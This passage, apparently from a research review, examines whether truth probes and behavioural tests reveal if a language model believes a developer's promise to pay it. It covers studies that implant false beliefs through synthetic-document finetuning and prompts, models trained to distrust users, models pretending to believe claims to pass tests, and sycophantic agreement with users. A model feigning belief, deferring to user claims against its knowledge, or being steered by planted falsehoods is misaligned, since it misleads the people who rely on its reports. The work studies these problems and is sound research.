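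Real promises to AI systems are likely to be unusual text, since ordinary writing has few examples of a company conditionally offering money to its own model, perhaps with a special tag attached. A probe could give a middling reading on such an offer only because the text is unfamiliar, even if the model clearly represented the claim that the developer would pay as true or false.

### What a model believes and how much evidence it has

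Even a perfect reading of credence would leave out something that matters for a deal. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, a study from November 2026, separate the content of a belief, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is how much new evidence the prediction is worth. They used a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads. An ideal observer who starts with no preference and sees k heads in n tosses expects heads next with probability

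p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

An observer who has seen one head in two tosses gives the next toss a 0.5 probability of heads, and so does an observer who has seen 20 heads in 40. Four more heads in a row raise the first observer's prediction to 6/8, or 0.75, and the second's to 25/46, or about 0.54. The second prediction changes less because it was based on far more evidence.

To measure weight in a model, Li and colleagues gave it evidence with a known proportion of heads and then added m new tosses. They estimated how strongly its prediction depended on the old proportion, a, and on the new one, S. The weight of the old belief, in tosses, is

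w = m × a / S

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 16 × 64/16 = 64. The weight equals the number of tosses the belief is based on, regardless of how the observer got the evidence.

The nine models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, did not behave this way. Depending on the model, 64 tosses written out one by one counted as 20 to 53 tosses, and a summary of the same tosses ("so many heads, so many tails") counted as 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The wording of the question also changed the results. When a source told a model the coin's rate, two questions that should have had the same answer gave that statement very different weights. Under one question, new evidence had no effect, while under the other, the statement counted as much as 54 tosses.

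That case is the most like a promise. Li and colleagues' prompt stated that a source's earlier reports had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time, then gave the source's claim about the coin. The model had to weigh the claim without being able to check it. But the claim concerned a coin, the source had no stake in the outcome, and the measurements came from the models' predictions, not from a truth probe.

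The same distinction applies to promises. Suppose one developer has kept 6 of 8 earlier promises and another has kept 69 of 98. By the formula above, a model should give each developer's next promise a credence of 0.7. If each developer then breaks three promises, the credence should drop to 7/13, or 0.54, for the first and to 70/103, or 0.68, for the second. A probe that measured credence perfectly would return 0.7 for both beforehand, so its scores would not show this difference. A score that depends only on a belief's content must be the same for two beliefs that differ only in weight, and if it also depends on weight, it is no longer a credence.

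A three-way probe could in principle represent both credence and the amount of evidence behind it, because its three probabilities contain two independent numbers. The balance between "true" and "false" could show credence, and a high "neither" could show that there is little evidence. We don't know whether a real probe behaves this way. The invented names in the training data train it to detect a complete lack of knowledge, whereas the developers in the example differ only in how much is known about them.

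The activation may not even contain the weight of the evidence at the point where a researcher reads it. Li and colleagues argue that models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out the weight again from the text each time they need it. When a model first reasoned through to the counts and wrote them down, it gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. A probe reading at the full stop of the promise comes before any such reasoning. The reading could be high because the developer's record looks good at a glance, and the model might still abandon the belief at the next piece of contrary evidence.

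Li and colleagues also steered the two 8-billion-parameter models along a direction in their activations, making them predict as if they had seen a different run of tosses. The effect disappeared after sixteen new tosses but persisted after a neutral passage of the same length. Similarly, steering a model's representation of a promise towards "true" might change its next answer without making the belief as resistant to new evidence as one based on a developer's record. Researchers who use steering to test whether a probe has found a belief should therefore check whether the effect persists after the model sees new evidence.

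Any experiment on promises can therefore add a second reading. After the first reading, the researcher adds the same bad news to every version of the prompt, such as a report that the developer missed one payment, and then takes a probe reading on a restatement of the promise placed after the news. Versions with equal first readings may differ on the second, and the difference indicates how much evidence each belief rested on. Known truths and falsehoods placed in the same positions would show how much of the change came from the added text alone.

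### Direct evidence on promises

No published study appears to have run a truth probe on a developer's promise to a model or any other claim about the developer's own intentions. The experiments on invented names use a probe, but no speaker vouches for the statements. Li and colleagues' coin experiment includes a source with a track record but doesn't use a probe. Schouten and colleagues use a probe on picture descriptions the model can't check, but the descriptions aren't attributed to anyone in particular. Every existing estimate of how a probe would score the $10,000 promise is therefore an extrapolation from statements that differ from it in important ways.

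Promises also lack the true and false labels that these methods need. A researcher can create labeled examples by keeping the wording of a promise fixed and changing the text before it. In one version, a bank record shows that the developer has already put the money in an account that it cannot withdraw from. In another, a letter to the charity cancels the payment. A third contains an unrelated document of similar length. The researcher labels the promise true in the first version, false in the second and neither in the third. Because the promise uses the same words each time, this removes the confusion with strange names. A probe trained this way could still learn to detect words such as "account" or "cancel", so its score on an unsupported promise would mean little unless it also worked on prompts with other kinds of evidence, such as a witness's report or a court order.

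## Experiments that vary who makes the claim

None of the probe experiments described so far changed a claim's source while keeping its wording the same. Changing only the speaker's track record would help separate credence from textual plausibility and assertion, neither of which would change.

Most studies that vary who makes a claim record only the model's answers. These studies can show which differences between speakers affect behaviour, and so which ones a probe experiment should vary, but not what changed inside the model.

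### Behavioural studies of source and wording

*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics. Each question appeared in 13 versions: alone, after a right or wrong claim from a user or a document, and after claims from both, in either order. A user's claim might be "The answer is bank, I assume", and a document's "The answer is bank, documents say". The paper calls these prompts "probes", but all its results come from the models' answers and the probabilities they gave to the options.

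The main measure is how much a correct claim from each source multiplies the odds of a right answer. For GPT-4o on the mathematics problems, a user's claim multiplied the odds by 1.18 and a document's by 2.57, a user-to-document ratio of 0.46. This ratio averaged 0.895 across the 54 combinations of model and question set and was below 1 in 39 of them. In the Llama family, the average fell from 1.19 before instruction tuning to 0.85 after it, so tuning switched the models from favoring users to favoring documents.

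Some of the preference could come from how confident the claims sound, since "I assume" is weaker than "documents say". But on the mathematics problems the users' wording was mostly firmer ("I calculate"), and the average ratio was 0.84, almost the same as the 0.85 for everyday knowledge. The preference nearly vanished when the claim was a full sentence that repeated details from the question, with ratios of 0.97 and 0.99. Similarly, a detailed promise might reduce the effect of a short label saying who made it. If so, a probe experiment that changed only "a developer" to "an anonymous user" could find no effect even if the probe measured credence well.

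Most of the models were also bad at telling right claims from wrong ones. On average, they switched from a wrong answer to a source's right one 78 to 90% of the time, depending on the source and question set, but kept a right answer against a source's wrong claim only 31 to 41% of the time. Telling Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, to rely only on its own knowledge raised the share of right answers it kept from 45% to 57%. That instruction contains no evidence about any question, so the model had probably agreed with some of the earlier claims because it was expected to.

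*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, July 2026) is a behavioural study that varied how a speaker puts a false claim, such as "London is the capital of France". The researchers expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways each, for 65,778 items. For each item, they asked the model two questions, in this example whether London is the capital and whether Paris is. A model counted as accepting the claim if it answered "yes" and then "no", and as keeping its own view if it answered "no" and then "yes". The analysis covers 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and includes only facts that the model got right without the claim.

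Appeals to authority ("According to the World Factbook") ranked as significantly more persuasive than chance would predict. Weak wording ("might be") and reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes") ranked as significantly less persuasive. These rankings are consistent with sensitivity to evidence. However, commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and the tone people use with small children also ranked as more persuasive, although neither gives evidence for the claim. So did "Suppose London is the capital of France", which doesn't assert the claim. A model that answers "London" after "suppose" is most likely answering within the supposition, so acceptance in this study is a poor measure of credence.

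Models can learn the capital of France in training, but they have no way to check a claim that a developer will pay. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested something closer to an unverifiable claim, using short descriptions of pictures, as Schouten and colleagues did. Each model estimated the probability of a statement about the scene before and after receiving one new sentence, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The new sentences moved the estimates in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points, depending on the model and its settings. The "Someone said that" introduction reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations, which included recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

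A modest discount for hearsay is sensible. But in several configurations, "someone said" also made estimates move in the wrong direction more often, so the lower average came partly from these reversals and not only from smaller movements in the right direction. An average over many probe readings could hide the same mixture of weaker and reversed responses.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) has the behavioural design best suited to promises. In its prompts, two invented villagers each make a weekly yes-or-no forecast about the river, and a log shows that one was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. One of them then endorses an explanation that the model cannot check, for example that a recurring fever comes from conditions in the goat pens. Six models rated how likely the explanation was, from 0 to 100. Guan swapped the villagers' names between prompts so that the names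 could not explain a difference in the ratings.

Under the formula from the coin experiment, the better villager's new river forecasts should be right with probability 19/22, or 0.86, and the other villager's with probability 11/22, or 0.5. If both outcomes are otherwise equally likely, the models should rate the two villagers' forecasts 36 points apart. The models' ratings differed by 15.5 to 41.1 points. For natural explanations such as the goat pens, the difference was 18 to 30 points in five models but only 3.3 in Llama-3.3-70B.

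When the same villagers blamed spirits of the burial ground, the difference was between −0.1 and 5.8 points. The ratings for spirits started near zero, which left little room to fall. But when Guan told the models to answer as residents of a village where people think spirits exist, the starting ratings rose to between 26 and 63, and the gap between natural and spiritual explanations remained in four of the five models.

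Models therefore seem to apply a speaker's record only to matters they treat as related. A developer's history of accurate technical statements might do little to make its promise to pay more credible, so an experiment on promises should use a history of kept and broken promises. Guan did not read any activations, but the design would work well with a truth probe. The sentence about the goat pens is the same in every prompt, so a frozen probe could read the activations at its full stop after each villager's endorsement.

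### Reading truth and the user's belief separately

A model can also use the speaker's identity to infer what the speaker probably believes. Models from 2024 often confused what the user believed with what was true. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave fifteen of them prompts in which a user states a belief, such as that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and asks whether the user holds it. The correct answer is "yes" even if the belief is false. For false beliefs, the models answered "yes" 54.4% of the time when the belief was the user's and 80.7% of the time when it was someone else's.

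Those results are about the model's answers, and a model might answer wrongly even if it represents what is true and what someone believes separately. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for separate representations in Mistral-7B in the attention-head study mentioned earlier. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk while Noor isn't looking. "The jug contains oat milk" is now false, but Noor believes it. Many heads encoded what was true in the story. Fewer encoded the protagonist's belief, and some of those also encoded what was true.

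They also tested whether these directions affected the model's answers. Unmodified, Mistral answered 33% of questions about such false beliefs correctly. Adding the direction for the protagonist's belief lowered accuracy slightly, to 30%. Adding a direction for the combination "the protagonist believes it and it is false" raised it to 66%, but accuracy on stories in which the protagonist was right fell from 95% to 85%. A direction can therefore predict what a character believes but barely affect the model's answers about that belief.

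The story format leaves out the user. In *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (December 2025), Kamdar ran a similar test on conversations with Qwen3-8B. The test used 121 factual claims, many of them common misconceptions, such as that the Great Wall is visible from space. A second model played a user who believed the claim, disbelieved it or was unsure, without saying "I believe". In the longer conversations, the user talked about something else for three to six turns, then asked a neutral question about the original subject.

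Kamdar fitted one probe to predict whether the claim was true and another to predict which of the three attitudes the user had. Both read the last token of a user's message, and Kamdar tested them on claims left out of training. The baseline was a classifier that used only the words of the conversation.

| Where the probe read | Predicted label | Probe accuracy | Words-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
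| First message | Truth of the claim | 80.2% | 58.8% |
| First message | User's belief | 93.1% | 86.4% |
| After the change of subject | Truth of the claim | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| After the change of subject | User's belief | 81.7% | 57.9% |

The user's wording in the first message reveals most of the answer, so the later result is stronger evidence that the activations contain information about the user's belief.

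Kamdar then stopped the last token from drawing on the part of the first message that revealed the user's attitude, and refitted the probes. Accuracy on the user's belief fell to 38 to 40%, close to the one in three expected from guessing, while accuracy on truth stayed above 80%. This suggests that the model looks up the user's attitude in the earlier text when it needs it. The result is weaker evidence that the model represents truth and the user's belief separately. The user's attitude appears only in the first message, but the final question still mentions the subject, so the model can recall the relevant fact without that message.

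Separate decoding does prove something useful. Every claim appeared with all three kinds of user, so the truth probe could not have succeeded by reading the user's belief. But an accurate truth probe can still be sensitive to that belief, as these invented readings show:

| Claim | User believes it | User disbelieves it |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| False | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, this probe classifies every claim correctly, even though the user's belief moves every reading by 0.2. The shift causes no errors here because the model's knowledge keeps the readings for true and false claims far apart. The model has no such knowledge for a promise, so a shift of 0.2 could move the reading across the cut-off. Researchers who fit two probes should therefore report how far the user's belief moves the truth reading, as well as each probe's accuracy.

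Separate decoding also doesn't show that the model uses either signal. Kamdar steered along the direction for the user's belief, but this didn't reliably change the model's responses. The directions for different claims were almost unrelated, with a typical cosine of 0.1 to 0.2, so there may be no general direction for "the user believes this" in a model of this size. Kamdar also tried swapping activations between conversations, but this often produced unusable text, possibly because of a bug.

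*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) shows how a user's next message can affect a frozen probe's reading. Tran fitted the probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a short factual question was correct, then applied it to the model's answer after the user replied. In some conversations, the user asked again without offering any evidence. When Qwen2.5-7B then repeated a wrong answer, the reading rose on 79 of 80 questions. It also rose when the model switched to the right answer, and fell when the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

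On this model, the probe seems to have partly tracked whether the model would keep its answer. The pattern did not hold on four other models when Tran used questions left out of the probe's training, so it may not be general. The probe also read the model's own answer, not the user's claim. Still, if a frozen probe's reading rose after a speaker repeated a promise to pay, that would be poor evidence that the model had become more confident of payment.

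### Models trained to distrust people

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, October 2026) combined activation readings with choices that had stakes within a game. The study used synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as fact, to give copies of Qwen3-32B four different views of the people who use AI assistants. Each set of documents gave users a different main motive: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate goals of their own, or simply finishing a task. The four sets used the same 1,625 scenarios and document types, and each contained about 12,000 documents. Kumar and colleagues call the models trained on the first two sets prosocial and antisocial.

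The researchers read the models' beliefs using the method from *Truth is Universal*. They fitted a truth direction on the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish translations along with their negations. They then applied it unchanged to the trained copies, taking the reading in layer 49 at the last token of each statement. The direction still separated held-out true and false statements in every copy, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00. Each copy's reading was higher for the account of users in its own documents than for the other three accounts. The result also held for nine more specific claims from each set of documents. When the researchers negated the claims, the reading for a copy's own account fell relative to the others.

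This is good evidence that training can make a frozen probe read new claims about people as true, but it doesn't rule out that the probe is tracking textual plausibility. Training a model on documents in which users exploit others makes the claim that users do this more likely as text and its negation less likely, so a probe that tracked likelihood could show the same pattern. The success on cities and translations shows only that the direction still worked on ordinary facts.

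The behavioural part used a trust game. The model starts with $10 and chooses how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. The prompt described the other player as a person, an AI-assistant user or an AI agent, sometimes with a record of exchanges with earlier participants. In one variation, a random device with the same record set the amount returned, and the other player kept the rest. The table gives the average amounts sent when the record covered ten exchanges.

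| Who decides the return | Past returns | Prosocial model sends | Antisocial model sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | about $8.6 | $7.3 |
| An AI-assistant user | Generous | about $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.19 |

After the same exploitative record, the antisocial model sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a device, so its distrust was specific to people. Expected profit cannot easily explain the $7.19, because the device had also returned very little. The model may have treated a random device's past results as uninformative about its next one, or it may have put more weight on avoiding being cheated by a person than on avoiding losing money. If a truth probe gave higher readings on "The sender will get at least $10 back" for the device than for the person,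 the first explanation would be more likely.

The case of the AI-assistant user with a generous record gives the clearest reason not to infer belief from choices. In a separate prompt, Kumar and colleagues asked each model to predict how much it would get back if it sent all $10. The predictions were almost equal, at $14.9 and $15.2, yet the prosocial model sent about $8.6 and the antisocial model $3.7. If returns were proportional for smaller amounts, the prosocial model would end up with about $14.3 and the antisocial model with about $11.9, so the antisocial model passed up money it had predicted it would get.

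The researchers estimated expectations from the probabilities that the models gave to five broad ranges, so they could have missed a small real difference. But the split between expectations and choices also appeared in a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Without a record of the other person's behavior, its antisocial version expected slightly more back from an unfamiliar person than the prosocial version did ($13.2 against $12.6) but sent much less ($1.1 against $3.4). A model that turned down a developer's deal might likewise believe the promise and refuse for another reason. The device result was less consistent, because antisocial OLMo also sent more to a device than to a person after exploitative records but sent the device less than prosocial OLMo did.

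The experiment does not show whether a probe reading responds to a speaker's track record. Finetuning put the beliefs about users into the models' weights, while the records of past exchanges were in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues applied the truth direction to the documents' claims about users, but never to a claim about the player whose record the model had just read.

Trained-in beliefs may also affect how a model treats a developer. When asked to rate how ethically AI companies behave compared with other companies, on a scale from −2 to 2, the prosocial model averaged 0.65, the original model 0.03 and the antisocial model −1.33. These ratings differed even though the training documents were not about the conduct of AI companies. Two models given the same promise and the same record could therefore start with very different levels of trust in the developer.

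A model's starting belief can be so strong that a record has no effect on it. In another test, Kumar and colleagues showed the models requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose, each after five earlier requests from the same user. With the other three sets of documents, the models attributed bad intent 26 to 29 percentage points more often after an exploitative history than after a helpful one. In the antisocial model, the difference was zero. Without any history, it attributed bad intent to 99% of these requests, so an exploitative history could hardly raise the figure, but a helpful one had room to lower it. If a model expected every developer to cheat, a probe could give the same low reading after good and bad records and still be measuring the model's credence correctly.

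## Experiments that compare prompted claims with trained-in ones

Slocum and colleagues gave a model the same 24 false claims both through training and in its prompt, which Kumar and colleagues did not do. A claim repeated in thousands of training documents should be closer to ordinary knowledge than one the model has just read, so the comparison gives a rough standard for judging a claim like the $10,000 promise.

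### How the model received the claims

Nine of the claims were egregiously false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Five were subtler technical falsehoods, such as the idea that Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane. The other ten concerned news events, half from before the model's training cutoff and half from after it. In August 2022, for example, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion rights from the state constitution, but in the false version they approved it by 52% to 48%. Each claim came with several paragraphs of invented evidence and consequences.

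Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B. For the prompted condition, Slocum and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 system prompts that presented the claim as convincingly as possible. They kept the one that worked best when Llama saw the true and false accounts together and had to choose between them. That prompt worked better than pasting the invented background into the prompt or adding 20 example exchanges, eight of which treated the claim as true.

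The trained-in condition used synthetic document finetuning on 40,000 generated documents about the claim and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The researchers also tried editing particular associations in the weights, such as changing the baking temperature for cakes from 350°F to 450°F. These edits often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest and did poorly throughout, so the informative comparison is between prompting and training.

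### Claims that the model used and then dropped

| Test | Claim in the prompt | Claim trained in |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and estimates that involve the claim indirectly | The model usually uses it | The model usually uses it |
| An instruction to doubt what it was taught | Belief falls substantially | Belief falls slightly |
| A request to find errors in a text that assumes the claim | Belief falls substantially | Belief mostly survives, except for the least plausible claims |
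| A four-turn debate with another model | The model often abandons the claim | The model usually defends it |
| A standard truth probe | Reads as true, except for the most egregious claims | Reads as true, except for the most egregious claims |
| A standard probe after an instruction to doubt | The reading falls more | The reading falls less |

Prompted claims affected the model's answers even to distantly related questions. One invented finding was that traders unconsciously set prices at Fibonacci ratios. When a user asked for advice on redesigning a finance degree, the prompted model recommended psychology courses and cited the invented research, in nearly the same words as the trained model. The prompted model also kept treating the claims as true when Slocum and colleagues asked their questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

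However, a model can cite a claim without relying on it. In another test, the models estimated the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The prompted model cited the Fibonacci finding as a source of demand and estimated $23 million, while the model with edited weights did not mention the finding and estimated $23.4 million. A grading model judged whether each response fitted the false account better than the true one, so a response could count as using the claim even if the claim had little effect on the result. A draft of the charity's budget would avoid this problem, because the $10,000 would change the total.

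The grading also left out ambiguous responses. On open-ended questions about later events, the original model refused to answer about half the time and the trained model about 20% of the time. The scores cover only the remaining answers. Applied to promises, this rule would discard the reply "I can't verify that", as Hofweber and colleagues' formula does.

In the Kansas vote example, the system prompt asserted that the amendment had passed, and the prompted model repeated this when asked normally. When told to answer from first principles and warned that it had just been finetuned on something false, it answered that voters had defeated the amendment. When asked to find the error in a text about the vote, it also gave the real figure of 59% against. The model trained on the false account continued to give the false result in both cases.

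The debate was less decisive. The opposing model mostly argued that the story was implausible, for example because a narrow vote could hardly have had such immediate legal effects. The prompted model eventually called its account "problematic" but never stated the real result. This looks more like a polite concession to pressure than a return to what the model had learned in training.

### What dropping a claim can show

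Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted models never genuinely believed the claims. But a model that did believe a claim might also drop it after a warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a prompted claim a credence of 0.8. It then learns that something it was taught is false. If it would get this warning 90% of the time when the claim is false and 10% of the time when it is true, its credence should fall to

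0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

A model that started at 0.1 would fall to about 0.01. Both models would now answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, although only one of them had doubted the claim from the start.

A milder instruction, which asked the model to scrutinise its knowledge without telling it that anything was false, avoids some of this ambiguity. Belief in the prompted claims still fell substantially, while belief in the trained-in claims barely changed. The instruction provided no new evidence, so the drop suggests that the model had given the prompted claims little credence, or had accepted them without checking them against its existing knowledge.

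Neither explanation applies easily to the promise. A model that reasons more about the Kansas vote can recall the real result, but it has nothing to recall about whether the developer paid. The claims about later events are a closer match because the training data did not contradict them. However, the original model already tended to favour the false versions of these events, so the prompt had little left to change. A better control would give the model true claims that it cannot verify and challenge those too. If the model dropped them just as often, the test would be measuring how readily it gives in to a challenge.

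Trained-in claims are also an imperfect standard for belief, because the model absorbed them with little regard for the evidence. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the training documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and this made no difference. They then warned in each document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The warning weakened only the egregious claims, even though the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them directly.

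Claims in a prompt, by contrast, had more effect when they seemed more authoritative. The full true or false account had the least effect in a system prompt, more in a user's statement, and the most in a web search result. A search result with the true account substantially reduced even trained-in beliefs, and one with the false account made the original model give false answers.

The prompted claims were therefore less stable but more sensitive to their apparent source. A developer asking whether a model trusts a promise should want this sensitivity. If a model still expected the $10,000 after reading a reliable report that the payment was cancelled, its belief would count as deep by this standard, even though the model should have dropped it.

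Adding the persuasive system prompt to a model already trained on the claim barely increased belief in the subtle claims and earlier events. It significantly reduced belief in the egregious claims, possibly because the prompt drew attention to their absurdity.

### What the standard probe detected

Slocum and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe at layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter model, using 200 true and false statements. Each statement was a short exchange in which a user described something, such as a Colombian airline, and the assistant placed it in one of two categories. An exchange counted as true if the assistant chose correctly. The probe read the last token of the answer. It also worked on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements.

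They then applied it to 40 multiple-choice questions about each planted claim. One question might be whether gravity follows an inverse square or an inverse cube law, and the probe scored both answers. A question counted towards the "implanted belief rate" only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. A general upward shift in readings would not meet this criterion, because it would make both answers look true.

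Prompted claims met this strict criterion in most cases. The standard readings differed little between claims the model was about to abandon and claims it would defend for four turns. A high reading on the developer's promise would be equally weak evidence of a settled belief.

The instruction to doubt changed the answers and lowered the probe readings, and it lowered the readings more for prompted claims than for trained-in ones. This fits the idea that the probe measures credence, since a warning is a reason for doubt, but it fits the expected-answer explanation equally well. The probe was trained on an assistant's right and wrong choices. A system prompt that affirms the inverse cube law makes that option the expected choice, and the instruction to doubt shifts the expectation to the other option.

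The probe classified the planted claims as true less consistently when they appeared in an ordinary conversation instead of a multiple-choice answer. It also made more mistakes on the unmodified model in conversations, so part of the difference probably came from the probe transferring poorly to that format.

Training can also affect how well a probe works, which complicates comparisons with prompting. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that finetuning on false facts made true and false statements harder to separate with a linear probe. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, found that a frozen direction still separated ordinary facts well after they trained the model on documents about users. Before comparing readings on trained-in and prompted claims, a researcher should check that the probe works equally well on unrelated facts in both conditions.

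### Adversarial truth probes

A standard probe learns from ordinary facts and has never seen a planted falsehood. The adversarial probes had planted falsehoods in their own training data, labelled as false. Slocum and colleagues built them in four steps:

1. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents about 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and collected 20 further facts that the documents did not cover.
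2. They wrote true and false answers to multiple-choice questions on all 60 subjects and labelled them according to the real world. The answer that agreed with a planted falsehood was therefore labelled false.
3. They fitted a linear probe at layer 15 on 59 of the subjects.
4. They tested the probe on the remaining subject, and repeated the process with other subjects left out.

If the probe classifies an unseen planted falsehood as false, the model's activations must contain something that planted falsehoods share and truths lack. If it classifies the falsehood as true, the procedure has found no such signal for that claim.

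The probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all the claims about later events and three of the five about earlier ones. Even probes built to detect trained-in claims therefore did not distinguish the most plausible ones from real knowledge.

The 20 true claims in the documents are a control, because without them a probe could succeed by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents, whether or not it was true. When Slocum and colleagues left these claims out of the probe's training data, the probe caught more of the falsehoods about earlier events but still missed all those about later ones.

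Even with this control, detecting a falsehood does not prove that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues broke down one adversarial probe's direction using a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can often interpret. Some features responded to conspiracy theories and false geography, as one would hope. Others responded to words about what is normal or traditional, probably because the synthetic documents often described their claims as surprising. Another responded to hypothetical questions, such as how long a snail would take to travel round the moon. The model may therefore represent some planted claims similarly to imaginary scenarios.

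Slocum and colleagues seem to give conflicting accounts of prompted claims. In their paper's introduction, they describe the internal representations of these claims as distinct from those of genuine knowledge, but in their published summary, they report that prompting produces representations that resemble those of true statements. The summary's account concerns the standard probe on Llama 3.3 70B, where they tested prompting directly and found high implanted belief rates. Since that result supports the opposite conclusion from the introduction's, the introduction's account can rest only on the adversarial probes.

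The support for the first statement is less clear. The detailed methods for the adversarial probes describe training the claims into the model, with 40,000 documents for each claim, but do not explain how prompted claims were used. The results mention that the probes worked for most "implanted facts and methods", which suggests that other methods were included. The result for standard probes is therefore the firmer finding about prompted claims, and it should concern anyone who plans to use an ordinary truth probe to check whether a model represents a promise as true.

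An adversarial probe for prompts would need the same kind of control. Developers could train it to separate known truths from known falsehoods stated in equally persuasive system prompts. But the probe might instead learn to detect conflicts between the prompt and the model's stored knowledge. That would explain why the existing probes missed the claims about later events, where no such conflict exists. A promise to pay creates no such conflict either, so the probe could classify it as true even if the model distrusted the developer.

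### Pretending to believe

A model might also pass behavioural tests of belief by role-playing. One critic of these tests told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly and to answer every question as if this were true. The model scored 100% on all four tests from the earlier work that Slocum and colleagues built on. Its scores stayed at or near 100% when the prompt also warned of false training or stated the true fact. The model had only been told to pretend, so the tests could not distinguish belief from role-play.

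Slocum and colleagues ran a similar control with a nearly identical instruction. The model that was pretending also did well on ordinary questions, but it did poorly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. They take this as evidence that models with trained-in claims are not simply pretending. The two results conflict on whether scrutiny exposes a pretence, possibly because this depends on the claim or on which instruction the model prioritises.

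Both the critic and Slocum's team also asked questions where a false answer could hurt someone, reasoning that a model trained to avoid harm would then stop pretending. The critic used the claim that bleach is an effective sports drink and wrote questions from users about to drink it. The model prompted to pretend endorsed the claim in about 20% of its answers, and a model trained on the claim did so even less often. This result is hard to interpret because the training may have been too weak to implant such an absurd claim. In the Slocum team's version, the trained models kept endorsing subtle claims and claims about earlier events far more often than the prompted model did.

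This is better than asking more questions because it gives the model a reason to stop pretending, but it still isn't decisive. The critic also found that another model, R1, would go along with a harmful scenario even when the prompt marked it as fiction. A model could likewise accept a developer's deal, even to its own disadvantage, as part of a story in which developers keep their word.

The critic also assumes that a model does not really believe a plain false statement in its system prompt, and therefore considers a test bad if prompted models pass it. This assumption is reasonable for the honey claim, which the model has good reason to reject. It may not hold for a promise, where the aim is to find out whether a model believes something it has only read. A test of belief in promises would need to distinguish a model that trusts the developer from one told to act as if it did.

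### Beliefs about the model itself

Two experiments from 2026 gave a model beliefs about itself, both in the prompt and through training, but neither used a truth probe. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, synthetic documents described a belief that Qwen supposedly held and made clear that the belief was false. One such belief was that a particular enzyme works without lipoic acid. The researchers asked eight questions about what Qwen believes and eight about the fact itself.

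With up to 30,000 tokens of these documents in the prompt, the model reported that Qwen held the false belief but did not adopt the belief itself, whether the system prompt called it Qwen or Claude. After training on about 20,000 of the documents, it sometimes gave the false answer. It generally did so more often when the prompt called it Qwen, and most often when told to role-play as Qwen. The effect was smaller for beliefs that could harm the user, such as the belief that a toxic nickel compound forms only at industrial temperatures.

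The documents themselves said that the belief was false, so a reader who trusted them completely should have given the same answers as the prompted model. Those answers are therefore not evidence of distrust. They show that the model could distinguish a statement about its own beliefs from a statement about the world while both were in the prompt. Training partly blurred this distinction. A developer who wrote "You trust us to pay" might therefore get a model that says it trusts the developer but doesn't expect to be paid.

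In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten models one of six beliefs about themselves, such as being incapable or being lovable. In the trained condition, the models learned from about 340 short reactions to everyday events, written from the point of view of someone with that belief. In the prompted condition, the prompt stated the belief in one sentence or described a person who held it, sometimes with examples of the reactions.

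The models then chose one of six replies to each of 60 situations that tested other effects of the belief, such as how a person explains a setback. Training raised the share of choices that matched the belief by 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points, depending on the model. The most effective of the five prompts raised it by 6.7 to 21.4 points. Prompts also reproduced 14 of the 16 effects that training had on behaviour in other tasks. For example, models given the belief that they were incapable were more likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions. Both exceptions were in Qwen3-8B.

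On these measures, a belief given in a prompt looks much like a trained one. But Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models simply preferred replies that resembled the text they had received. After they controlled for this similarity, the trained belief still had an effect, with a coefficient of 0.51. The coefficient for a description in the prompt fell from 0.28 to 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero.

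This supports the textual plausibility explanation for at least some prompted beliefs. The reply with the highest average log probability per token was counted as the model's answer, so a reply could win because its wording suited the prompt. But the control may also have removed part of a real effect, since replies that express a belief naturally resemble a description of it. Similar wording is a less likely explanation for the results on other tasks, because a description of an incapable person has little in common with a factual question. A probe experiment on promises could likewise take readings on consequences that share few words with the promise. After "We will give $10,000 to a charity you choose", a rise in the probe's reading on "The animal shelter can afford a new roof" would be harder to attribute to similar wording than a rise on "The charity will receive $10,000".

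## Experiments with role-play and long conversations

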